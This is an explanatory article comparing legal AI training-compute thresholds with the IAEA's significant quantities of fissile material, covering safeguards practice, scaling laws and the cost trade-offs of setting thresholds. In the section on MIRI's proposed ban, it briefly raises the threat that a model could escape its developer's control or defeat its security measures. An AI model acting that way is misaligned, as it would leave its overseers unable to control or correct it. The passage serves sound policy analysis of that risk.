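# Training-compute thresholds compared with fissile-material quantity limits

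## Fissile material, training compute and the limits set on each

A training-compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations set in a law on artificial intelligence (AI). A developer that uses more than that number to train a model takes on extra duties. It may have to notify a government, or test the model for dangerous abilities and publish how it manages the risk. The usual thresholds are 10^25 and 10^26 operations. As of December 2026, the European Union, South Korea and the US states of California, New York and Illinois have such laws.

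Writers on these laws often compare the compute thresholds with the amounts of plutonium and uranium around which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna organization that inspects civilian nuclear programs, plans its work. In both cases a government can measure an ingredient, while it cannot readily see a bomb being built in a hidden workshop or tell from outside what a half-trained model will be able to do. The IAEA carried out its first field inspection in 1962 and has had decades to learn what it can infer from an amount of material, how to count it and how to handle discrepancies. Compute thresholds date only from 2023. How much of the IAEA's experience applies to them depends on how alike the two quantities are, so this section starts with what each one measures.

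### Fissile material and safeguards

Fission is the splitting of an atomic nucleus, which releases energy and a few neutrons. If those neutrons go on to split more nuclei, they can start a chain reaction. Isotopes are variants of an element with different numbers of neutrons, and they vary greatly in how readily they split. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines fissile isotopes as those that undergo fission with neutrons of any energy, including slow ones. Uranium-235 and plutonium-239 are the most important fissile isotopes for weapons. Uranium-233 and plutonium-241 are also fissile, but uranium-238, by far the most common isotope of uranium, is not.

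Both of the main fissile materials take a great deal of industry to obtain. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, and a weapons program has to enrich it, which means raising that share by separating atoms whose masses differ by little more than one percent. The IAEA classifies uranium as low-enriched below 20% uranium-235 and high-enriched at 20% or above. Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces. It builds up in reactor fuel when uranium-238 captures a neutron and then decays, in two steps, into plutonium-239. To obtain it, a program has to dissolve the intensely radioactive spent fuel and extract the plutonium chemically, which is called reprocessing.

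Safeguards are the IAEA's system for checking that states do not use this material for weapons. Their main legal basis is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970. States that join without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. The treaty treats China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States differently. In those countries, the IAEA only picks sites and material to safeguard from a list the country offers.

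In a state with the standard, comprehensive agreement, the agency looks for diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared sites, and material or activities that the state has never declared. Diversion includes removing material for unknown purposes, so inspectors need not show that anyone is building a bomb.

Most safeguards work resembles an audit. Operators record the material that enters and leaves a facility, and inspectors compare those records with reports, measure and sample the material, seal containers and review surveillance footage. The IAEA cannot seize anything, so it relies on having a good chance of detecting a state diverting material in time for other governments to react, and on that prospect deterring states from trying.

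### The significant quantity

An audit needs some notion of how large a discrepancy matters. For safeguards that notion is the significant quantity (SQ): the approximate amount of nuclear material at which the IAEA can no longer exclude the possibility that someone could make a nuclear explosive device. The values now in use, according to the IAEA, are:

- 8 kg of plutonium;
- 25 kg of uranium-235, in uranium enriched to 20% or more;
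- 75 kg of uranium-235, in uranium enriched to less than 20%.

Uranium-233 has the same value as plutonium. For thorium, from which reactors can breed uranium-233, the value is 20 tonnes.

The uranium figures are for the mass of uranium-235 alone, so the total amount of uranium depends on its enrichment. About 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90% contains 25 kg of uranium-235, as does 125 kg enriched to 20%. For fuel enriched to 5%, a typical level for power reactors, the figure is 75 kg of uranium-235, which is contained in 1,500 kg of uranium. For natural uranium, the IAEA also gives an equivalent of 10 tonnes, which contains roughly 70 kg of uranium-235.

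Uranium below 20% enrichment is "indirect use" material because a state would have to enrich it further before using it in a weapon. The IAEA accounts for this in a second set of estimates, called conversion times, of how long a prepared state would need to turn a material into finished metal parts for a device. The estimate is 7 to 10 days for plutonium or high-enriched uranium already in metal form, one to three weeks for pure compounds, one to three months for material still inside irradiated fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium.

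An inspection plan depends on both quantity and time. Under the agency's standard criteria, inspectors check a facility thoroughly enough to conclude that no SQ has gone missing over an accounting period. These checks have to cover slow theft, in which a state takes small amounts that add up to an SQ over the period. Inspectors also return often enough to catch the sudden removal of an SQ.

An SQ is a planning figure for inspectors, not a legal limit, and the glossary that lists the values has no legal status. A country with a large civil nuclear industry may lawfully hold hundreds of SQs, and exceeding one does not change a state's obligations. Safeguards apply to amounts far smaller than one SQ, though a state may ask the IAEA to exempt material up to certain limits. SQs also "should not be confused with critical masses", according to the glossary. A critical mass is the smallest mass of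 a material that sustains a chain reaction in a given shape, density and surroundings, whereas an SQ also allows for the material a bomb-maker would lose in conversion and machining.

### Training compute

Compute thresholds apply to artificial neural networks. A network uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, in a fixed arrangement of calculations to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Before training, the weights are close to random and the output is nonsense. Training runs examples through the network, measures how far each output is from the right one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. A large model repeats this process over trillions of words.

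Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) refers to operations in general, since developers may one day move to whole-number arithmetic. The US state laws count "integer or floating-point operations" for the same reason.

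FLOP, a total number of operations, is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, the speed that chip makers advertise. The two differ as a car's distance travelled differs from its speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100, an AI chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second at the precision common in training. At full speed, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, so a developer would need about 53,000 of them to reach 10^25 in that time, and ten times as many to reach 10^26. Real training runs need more chips or more weeks because their chips run below the rated speed, though newer chips are several times faster than the A100.

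Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, and picks up grammar, facts and some ability to reason. Later stages refine the model. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, selected set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the training software shifts the weights toward whatever scored well. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining toward a threshold. The preamble to the EU's law also counts fine-tuning and the computing used to generate artificial training data.

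Training produces a file of weights. Anyone who has the file can copy it and run the model without repeating the training. Running a trained model is called inference, and the operations this takes are called inference compute. Inference compute does not count toward the thresholds used to decide whether the laws' duties apply, even if a developer uses far more of it than training compute.

Lawmakers care about total training compute because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between a model's training compute and how well it predicts text, and better prediction has tended to bring better performance on other tasks. The compute used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024, according to Heim and Koessler. At that rate, it takes about twenty months to grow tenfold,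 which is the gap between the EU and American thresholds.

### Compute thresholds in law

In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which set the first training-compute threshold with legal force. It required developers to report to the federal government on any model they were training, or planned to train, with more than 10^26 operations. It set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, because of concern about engineered pathogens. The order also required reporting on large computing clusters, which it defined by their speed in operations per second, regardless of their use.

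| Law | Threshold (total operations) | What crossing it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | A presumption of "systemic risk"; the provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity | In force; the July 2026 amendments left the number as it was |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26; 10^23 for biological-sequence models | Notice to the federal government, reports on the security of the weights, and results of tests in which staff try to provoke dangerous behavior | No longer in force; President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
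| US AI Diffusion Framework | 10^26 | An export license for the weights of unpublished models, with exceptions for close allies | No longer in force; the Commerce Department announced its rescission in May 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Public transparency reports and incident reports; large developers must also publish a safety framework | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Close to California's duties since its amendment | Enacted December 2025, amended March 2026 |
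| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 | The same template, plus yearly independent audits of large developers | Enacted mid-2026 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26, by enforcement decree | Risk assessment and mitigation over the system's life, and a system for handling safety incidents | In force since 22 January 2026 |

The European threshold is the lowest general one. It creates a presumption, which a provider may try to rebut with evidence that its model does not pose the risks in question. In July 2026 the EU revised its AI Act, mainly to simplify the law and postpone its rules on "high-risk" systems. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends Articles 50 and 56 but not Article 51, which contains the 10^25 figure. It also preserves the Commission's power to change the threshold without a new law, through a delegated act that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member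 states' governments object.

In the United States, the states have taken over from Washington in setting training-compute thresholds. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. According to Center Forward (2026), a policy organization, the act's main parts are published risk assessments and safety disclosures, incident reports and whistleblower protection. New York passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the two states at first differed markedly on definitions, obligations and penalties, but an amendment signed in March 2026 brought New York into line with California. Illinois followed with a law that closely tracks the definitions and thresholds of the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts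 Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

All three took their number from Executive Order 14110, or at least chose the same one. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the Illinois threshold matches the order's. Trump had revoked the order less than fifteen months after it was issued.

These laws place their heavier duties on "large frontier developers", which must have crossed the 10^26 threshold and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A university or small company with an unusually large model would face only the lighter duties. Illinois requires the most of large developers. According to LegiScan's summary of the bill, *IL SB0315*, each must publish a framework, updated every year, that covers catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, internal governance and the risks of the company's own use of its models. Illinois also requires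 an annual audit by an outside party, which the law firm Latham & Watkins describes as the first such requirement in American law.

In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey finds that all three states rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. He thinks mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi et al. (2026) similarly see the California law as a way to produce evidence for later policy.

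The state laws may not last in their present form. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) warns of possible challenges under Executive Order 14365, which the Trump administration issued against state AI laws. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that each of the three laws allows a developer to meet certain obligations by complying with a substantially equivalent federal standard. Congress had enacted no comprehensive framework by September 2026.

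None of the laws in the table forbids training a model of any size, so "limit" is a loose word for their compute thresholds, as it is for the SQ. A developer just below a compute threshold has no duties under that provision. But a state's duty to account for its plutonium doesn't depend on having a full SQ, so a state with half an SQ must still account to the IAEA for all of it.

### The comparison between compute and uranium

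The comparison with nuclear material predates the laws that set compute thresholds. In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leaders of OpenAI, proposed an international authority like the IAEA to inspect and audit AI projects above some threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, February 2024) made the fullest case for choosing compute as the thing to govern. It examined the ingredients of AI one by one and covered the nuclear comparison in an appendix, "The Compute-Uranium Analogy".

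Their argument begins with which of AI's inputs are hard to control. AI needs data, algorithms, compute, and people with the skill to combine them. Data and algorithms, like finished models, are information, so anyone can copy them without leaving less for others. Computing hardware is a physical good. A large training run is hard to hide because it often occupies thousands of specialized chips in a data center that draws a great deal of power. Suppliers can also refuse to sell the chips, and outsiders can measure how much computing a chip can do.

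Much of this holds for fissile material too. Inspectors can weigh plutonium and measure enrichment, much as an auditor can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the hours they ran. Fissile material and compute are both expensive. An enrichment plant or a reprocessing line is a major industrial undertaking, and the cost of a training run rises in proportion to its compute, so a high threshold does not affect students and small firms. Both also have few suppliers. Only a small number of countries enrich uranium commercially, and a handful of companies dominate the design and manufacture of AI chips and of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

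Sastry and colleagues describe policies that resemble nuclear controls, including an international registry of AI chips, compulsory reports from cloud providers on large training runs, and a requirement that several parties consent before a risky run can begin. They present these as options and disagree among themselves about which, if any, would be desirable.

The comparison uses "compute" in two senses. Chips are a stock, like uranium: they have serial numbers and locations, and they can sit idle. Training compute, the quantity used in the laws, is a count of operations that are over once the run ends. It leaves behind the weights and whatever records the developer kept. Uranium is therefore more like the chips than like the 10^26 operations, and arguments about supply and detection that are strong for hardware do not automatically support a threshold on operations.

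Sastry and colleagues also acknowledge weaknesses in their own case, including small specialized models with dangerous abilities and steady progress in algorithms and hardware. That progress points to the main difference between the two quantities. For a given shape, density and surroundings, the mass of plutonium that sustains a chain reaction is fixed by physics and has not changed since 1945. The link between training compute and dangerous capability is an observed pattern, and it changes as developers find ways to reach the same capability with fewer operations.

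## Deciding what the threshold is meant to do

Because training compute is only loosely correlated with dangerous capability, any threshold will cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. How much those errors matter depends on what the law does when a model exceeds the threshold, so legislators have to decide what the threshold is for before they choose a number.

A threshold can serve four purposes. It can trigger a reporting duty, so that a government learns about models it might not otherwise have heard of. It can select models for testing. It can create a presumption that a model is dangerous, which the developer may then try to disprove. Or it can ban the model. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, a reporting duty gives its developer some extra paperwork, while a ban prevents anyone from using the model.

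Most compute thresholds so far have served the milder purposes. Executive Order 14110 and the American state laws mainly require reporting or disclosure. The order did not require developers to test their models or protect the weights, though Heim and Koessler point out that having to report on both put strong pressure on companies to act. The EU's threshold creates a presumption and selects models for testing. The AI Diffusion Framework, which required export licenses, came closest to a ban. Some researchers want an outright ban on training above a given amount of compute.

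Training compute could also matter in court even without a formal threshold. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, suggests that judges might treat a very large training run as a sign that the developer should have foreseen harm.

### What a significant quantity is for

An SQ serves none of these four purposes. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the template for agreements with states that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons, sets no ceiling on what a state may own and requires inspectors to avoid hampering the state's economic and technological development. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the amount of material under safeguards is still growing, and the IAEA attributes its rising workload to the spread of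 nuclear power, not to wrongdoing.

The SQ sets how large a diversion inspectors must be able to detect. Suppose a store holds 500 sealed cans, each containing 2 kg of plutonium. The store holds 125 SQs, and one SQ (8 kg) fills four cans. Inspectors therefore work out how many cans they must measure to have a good chance of finding at least one empty can if someone has emptied four. If they choose 80 at random, the chance is about 50%. For a 90% chance, they need about 220.

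If the IAEA halved the SQ for plutonium to 4 kg, inspectors would have to look for two empty cans instead of four. They would need to measure nearly 150 cans instead of 80 to keep the same 50% chance of finding one, but the state could still own as much plutonium as before.

### Exemptions for small amounts

The safeguards rules that let a state ask the IAEA to exempt material are closer to a legal threshold. Some exemptions depend on the type of material or its use. The IAEA's glossary lists gram quantities in the sensing parts of instruments, recoverable material in non-nuclear uses, and plutonium that is more than 80% plutonium-238, an isotope useful mainly as a source of heat.

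Paragraph 37 of the 1972 template exempts small holdings whatever their use. The exempt material in a state may never exceed 1 kg of plutonium and enriched uranium combined, 10 tonnes of natural uranium or 20 tonnes of thorium, with similar limits for depleted uranium. Plutonium counts toward the kilogram at its full weight. Uranium enriched to 20% or more counts as its weight multiplied by its enrichment, and uranium enriched to less than 20% counts as its weight multiplied by five times the square of its enrichment. A state could therefore exempt 80 kg of uranium enriched to 5%, since 80 × 5 × 0.05² = 1. The limit is an eighth of an SQ for plutonium and a full SQ for natural uranium and thorium, which need far more processing before anyone could use them in a weapon.

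These limits apply to a state's total exempt holdings, so a state cannot escape safeguards by dividing a stockpile into small parcels. Compute thresholds apply to each model separately, so a developer could train twenty models just below 10^25 operations without triggering the EU's presumption. This is less of a loophole than it would be with plutonium, because a bomb-maker can combine twenty parcels of metal, while twenty small models do not add up to one large one.

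The IAEA's experience with states that hold little nuclear material offers a more direct warning. From 1974, a state with less than the paragraph 37 amounts, and no nuclear material in a facility, could suspend most safeguards procedures. It did not have to send the IAEA an initial inventory or let inspectors in, so the agency had little means of checking that its holdings were small. According to the IAEA's glossary, the agency's Board of Governors recognized this arrangement as a weakness in September 2005. The revised version requires an initial report and allows inspections.

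The American state laws have a similar gap. A developer that calculates its own total as just below 10^26 does not have to explain the calculation to the state. The EU has partly closed the gap with a lower threshold, 10^23, which helps it decide whether a model is "general-purpose" and so falls under its basic rules. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of such models must document the computing resources they used and show the record to the Commission's AI Office on request, although some open-source models are exempt. The 10^23 figure is only a guide. For example, a model above it that can only transcribe speech would not count as general-purpose.

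### How a provider can rebut the EU's presumption

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act classifies a model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to meet this condition. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies the rule. They do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

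A provider should estimate the compute before it starts the main pretraining run. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, so the notice can arrive before the model exists. The notice must state the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describe how the provider estimated it. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider should keep tracking the total, because later training may push it over the threshold.

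Article 52 lets the provider argue, in the same notice, that its model is an exception. The provider bears the burden of proof and should send actual or forecast test results and details such as the model's size, design and training data. The Commission then compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time and considers how far its compute exceeds the threshold. A model that would have been among the best in 2024 might therefore qualify for an exception in 2026. The Commission does not accept safety measures as grounds for an exception. In its view, a model that needs them still poses the risk, and the measures are part of the provider's obligations.

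Filing an objection does not suspend the provider's duties. Before rejecting an objection, the Commission sends the provider a draft decision and gives it a chance to respond. If the Commission confirms the rejection, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. If it accepts the objection, the duties end when it informs the provider, who has to notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

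The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientists, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. Article 52, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, also requires the Commission to publish a list of the models with systemic risk.

Safeguards have a comparable procedure, but no quantity triggers it. If the IAEA's Board finds that the agency cannot verify that a state has diverted no nuclear material, it may report the state to the UN Security Council. Under the IAEA's template, the Board must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it.

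### Compute as a first filter

The EU's procedure is close to what Heim and Koessler recommend. They accept that compute is a crude measure of risk, because the links from compute to capability and from capability to risk are both inexact. Tests of a model's capabilities are a better guide, but they are expensive and require a trained model, whereas a developer can estimate compute before training.

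Heim and Koessler therefore propose two stages, using training compute to identify the models that deserve attention and then capability tests to decide which safety measures the developer must take. Crossing the threshold should trigger only notification, testing and a few precautions, such as protecting the weights against theft. The developer may drop these precautions if the tests show they are unnecessary. Other regulators work similarly. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and does a full risk assessment only if it does. Heim and Koessler would also leave most AI rules independent of compute, since a small model can discriminate against job applicants or infringe copyright as easily as a large one.

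Governor Newsom of California objected to this use of compute in 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and more demanding bill. He asked whether a law should be based on a model's cost and compute or on its actual risks. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replies that a regulator can find a model's actual risks only by testing it, and still has to decide which models to test. Testing all of them would mean thousands of evaluations on models that almost certainly pose no such danger, and many startups could not afford them.

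This is a good argument for having some filter that is easy to apply. The argument for using compute in particular is that the alternatives are worse. The number of users, for instance, is unknown until after release. A year later, Newsom himself signed the milder SB 53, which includes a compute threshold.

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) focus more on a company's largest decisions, such as whether to begin a big training run or release a model, which they think compute should not determine. Other industries often settle such questions with a limit on the risk itself. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should be no more than one in a billion per hour of flight. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per year of a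 plant's operation.

Nobody can convert 10^26 operations into a probability of that kind. Koessler and colleagues conclude that compute should not set the conditions for going ahead. They would like risk estimates to set those conditions eventually, but consider them too unreliable now and recommend that companies rely mainly on capability tests in the meantime.

### Compute as a ban

The two-stage approach assumes that a system can be tested before it causes harm. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, thinks this may be false for the most capable systems. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* describes a treaty that would halt work on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until developers can build it safely.

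The treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of the American one. It would also ban using more than 10^23 operations to train an existing model further. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, developers would need approval in advance, and an international body could monitor and pause the work. People could keep using the models they already have, and the treaty would allow exceptions in areas such as medical technology.

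MIRI would rather ban dangerous capabilities directly, but developers can measure those only after training, by which time a dangerous system might be impossible to contain. They can limit compute in advance. MIRI therefore relies on compute figures, which it calls a best guess, for the kind of decision that Koessler and colleagues would not base on compute.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty also contains a ban, but it bans the weapon rather than an amount of material. That works partly because a state that diverts plutonium still has to turn it into a device. By the IAEA's estimates, this takes at least a week, and often months, during which other governments can react. A developer, however, can run a model as soon as training ends. If the main danger is what outsiders do with a released model, there is still time to test it before release. If the danger is that the model escapes its developer's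 control, or that someone steals it during training, a test after training may come too late. The early security measures that Heim and Koessler favor would help against theft, but much less against a model capable of defeating them.

### What the mistakes cost

An invented example shows how a threshold's purpose affects where it should be set. Suppose that 5 of 100 models are dangerous. A low threshold selects all 5 and 30 harmless ones, while a high threshold selects 4 dangerous models and 8 harmless ones. Assume for now that a review costs one unit, always identifies a dangerous model, and prevents the harm. M is the loss from missing a dangerous model, and H is the value lost when a ban removes a harmless one.

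| | No threshold | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models selected | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Harmless models selected | 0 | 8 | 30 |
| Total cost if selection means a review | 5M | 12 + M | 35 |
| Total cost if selection means a ban | 5M | 8H + M | 30H |

With reviews, the low threshold costs 23 units more than the high one and avoids one more miss, so it is better when a miss costs more than 23 units. If a miss costs between 3 and 23 units, the high threshold with reviews is better. If a miss costs less than 3 units, the reviews aren't worth doing.

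With a ban, the low threshold removes 22 more harmless models, so it is better only when M is greater than 22H. A useful model is normally worth far more than the cost of reviewing it. If H is 50 units, M has to be more than 1,100 units to justify the low threshold, and a ban is not justified at either level if M is less than 100. The example supports Heim and Koessler's rule that, other things being equal, stricter requirements call for a higher threshold.

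Reviewing the selected models and banning only those that fail lowers the figure again, even if the reviews are unreliable. Suppose they catch four in five dangerous models and wrongly fail one in ten harmless ones, with H still at 50. The low threshold then costs 35 units for reviews and 150 for three harmless models wrongly banned, and it misses one dangerous model. The high threshold costs 12 units for reviews and 40 for harmless models wrongly banned, and it misses an average of 1.8 dangerous models. The low threshold is better if a miss costs more than about 166 units, compared with 1,100 under the outright ban.

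MIRI combines the strictest consequence with the lowest threshold. This seems to break Heim and Koessler's rule, but the rule assumes other things are equal, and they are not if a miss could mean human extinction. M is then so large that it outweighs the loss of almost any number of harmless models. Reviews also offer little protection if the harm can occur before anyone carries them out. Someone who thinks a model trained with slightly more than 10^24 operations has almost no chance of causing such a disaster would put far fewer dangerous models in the table, and could use the same arithmetic to reject the ban.

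## Choosing the number from physics and from evidence

Anyone who sets a compute threshold at 10^24 operations rather than 10^26 is guessing how much training it takes to produce a dangerous model, and no calculation can show which guess is better. The experts who chose the IAEA's significant quantities had a firmer basis, because the mass of plutonium or uranium that sustains a chain reaction can be calculated from nuclear properties that physicists had measured by the 1940s.

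### The chain reaction and critical mass

A uranium-235 nucleus releases about two and a half neutrons on average when it splits, and a plutonium-239 nucleus releases nearly three. Some of these neutrons split other nuclei. Others escape through the surface of the material or enter a nucleus without splitting it. Physicists express the balance as the multiplication factor, k, which is the number of fissions in one generation divided by the number in the previous generation.

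When k is 0.9, 1,000 fissions lead to 900 in the next generation, then 810, and about 5 after fifty generations. After the same fifty generations, there are 1,000 if k is exactly 1 and more than 117,000 if k is 1.1. Material is subcritical when k is below 1, critical at 1 and supercritical above it. A power reactor runs steadily at k = 1.

Subcritical material still multiplies neutrons. At k = 0.9, one fission leads to an average of ten, including itself, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. At k = 0.99 the total is 100. In general it is 1/(1 − k), which grows without limit as k approaches 1. Enrico Fermi's team used this in Chicago in 1942, when they built the first reactor from layers of graphite and uranium. They measured the neutrons as the pile grew and worked out from the trend which layer would make it critical.

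A larger lump has a higher k because neutrons escape only through the surface. A sphere with twice the radius has eight times the volume but only four times the surface area. The average neutron has further to travel before it gets out, so it is more likely to hit a nucleus, and the lump loses a smaller share of its neutrons. The critical mass is the mass at which k reaches 1.

The critical mass of a bare metal sphere at normal density is about 10 kg for plutonium-239 and about 52 kg for uranium-235. For uranium, it rises steeply as enrichment falls, because uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and contributes few fissions. At 20% enrichment it is over 400 kg of uranium, which contains more than 80 kg of uranium-235. No amount of natural uranium metal can sustain a chain reaction by itself. Reactors that use it as fuel need graphite or heavy water to slow the neutrons, because slow neutrons are much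 more likely to split uranium-235.

Critical mass also depends on shape and surroundings. A sphere has the least surface for its volume, so a thin slab or a long cylinder needs more material to become critical. Plants that handle uranium or plutonium in solution often use tall, narrow tanks for this reason. Surrounding the material with a reflector, which bounces some escaping neutrons back, lowers the critical mass. Water acts as a reflector, so safety engineers have to consider what would happen if a storeroom flooded.

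A material therefore has many critical masses, one for each set of conditions. But once the conditions are fixed, competent physicists will calculate nearly the same value, and an experiment can check it.

### From critical mass to the significant quantity

The significant quantities (SQs) for plutonium (8 kg) and for uranium-235 in high-enriched uranium (25 kg) are below the critical mass of a bare sphere, which is only a reference case. Physics determines their general scale, but the exact values, which include an allowance for processing losses, are a convention.

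The convention is easiest to see at 20% enrichment, where the significant quantity (SQ) drops from 75 kg of uranium-235 to 25 kg even though critical mass changes smoothly. One SQ is therefore 377 kg of uranium at 19.9% enrichment but 125 kg at 20%. The IAEA also uses the same values for every state, although an experienced manufacturer would waste less material than a beginner.

Some critics consider the values too high. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued in the 1990s that a state could make a weapon with considerably less material. The IAEA has kept its figures.

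The critics and the IAEA differ by less than a factor of ten on the significant quantity (SQ), and nobody argues for an SQ of a few grams or several tonnes of plutonium. For general-purpose AI models, the thresholds in the laws and in MIRI's proposal differ by a factor of 100, and no one can show that the right number lies within that range.

### What a scaling law predicts

The closest equivalent in AI to the physics of critical mass is the scaling law. Developers train a series of small models, measure how well each one predicts text it has not seen, and extrapolate to a much larger model. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind published the best-known formula in 2022, after training more than 400 models. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, still treat it as the basic model of how compute and data affect a model's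 predictions:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the pretraining loss, the model's average penalty for its predictions of the next token (a word or piece of a word). The penalty is larger when the model gave a lower probability to the token that came next. N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on.

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The term A/N^a is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited data. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to their experiments and estimated E at 1.69, A at 406, B at 411, a at 0.34 and b at 0.28.

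The formula depends on compute through N and D, since training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. The table shows the formula's results with these constants at 20 tokens per parameter, close to the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues found most efficient.

| Training compute | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss | Loss above the floor E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 29 billion | 0.58 trillion | 2.01 | 0.32 |
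| 10^24 | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1.92 | 0.23 |
| 10^25 | 290 billion | 5.8 trillion | 1.85 | 0.16 |
| 10^26 | 910 billion | 18 trillion | 1.80 | 0.11 |
| 10^27 | 2.9 trillion | 58 trillion | 1.77 | 0.08 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes a little under 30% of the loss above the floor. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, reanalyzed the data in 2024 and got different constants, but the curve was still smooth. It has no point like k = 1, above which a chain reaction grows instead of dying out.

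It is also hard to infer from the loss what a model can do. Perplexity expresses the loss on a more intuitive scale. At 10^25 operations, the model in the table has a perplexity of 6.4, meaning it is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 6.4 equally likely options. At 10^26, the perplexity is 6.1. Nobody can tell from those two figures whether the second model could help someone grow a pathogen when the first could not. MIRI, discussing its own proposal, calls loss "itself meaningless" until someone ties it to real-world abilities. It adds that scaling laws assume fixed algorithms and data quality, both of which are improving quickly.

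Researchers have tried to make the connection with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many of them into one score. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that imply a gain of about 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute, and describe the relationship as nearly a straight line across many orders of magnitude. So the average of many abilities also rises smoothly, with no obvious point at which danger begins.

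Individual abilities improve less regularly with scale. Heim and Koessler note that an ability can jump, or appear to, depending on how finely researchers measure it. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model fails if it gets any of them wrong. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task 11% of the time. At 90% per step it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time. Steady improvement on the steps therefore looks like a sudden gain in the whole skill. On a few tasks, larger models have done worse than smaller ones, though on some of these the trend reversed with further scaling.

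In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) also find that compute helps predict average performance over many tasks but is not a reliable guide to performance on any one of them. This is awkward for regulators, who usually worry about a few particular abilities, such as finding security flaws or designing pathogens.

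Even knowing what a model can do is not enough to determine its risk, because the harm also depends on how many people want to misuse it, whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and how well hospitals, banks and governments cope. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. If each correlation were 0.8 and the errors at each step were independent, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5.

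### How the numbers were picked

Lawmakers had no danger point to aim for, so they based their thresholds on existing models. The European Commission, quoted in Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), explained that 10^25 operations approximated the compute behind the most advanced models of the time. It thought that models above this level could pose systemic risks because their capabilities were "not yet well enough understood". This reasoning rests on how little was known about the models, not on evidence that 10^25 operations make a model dangerous. Erben and colleagues agree that the number was "likely" meant to capture models as capable as the best ones at the time of drafting.

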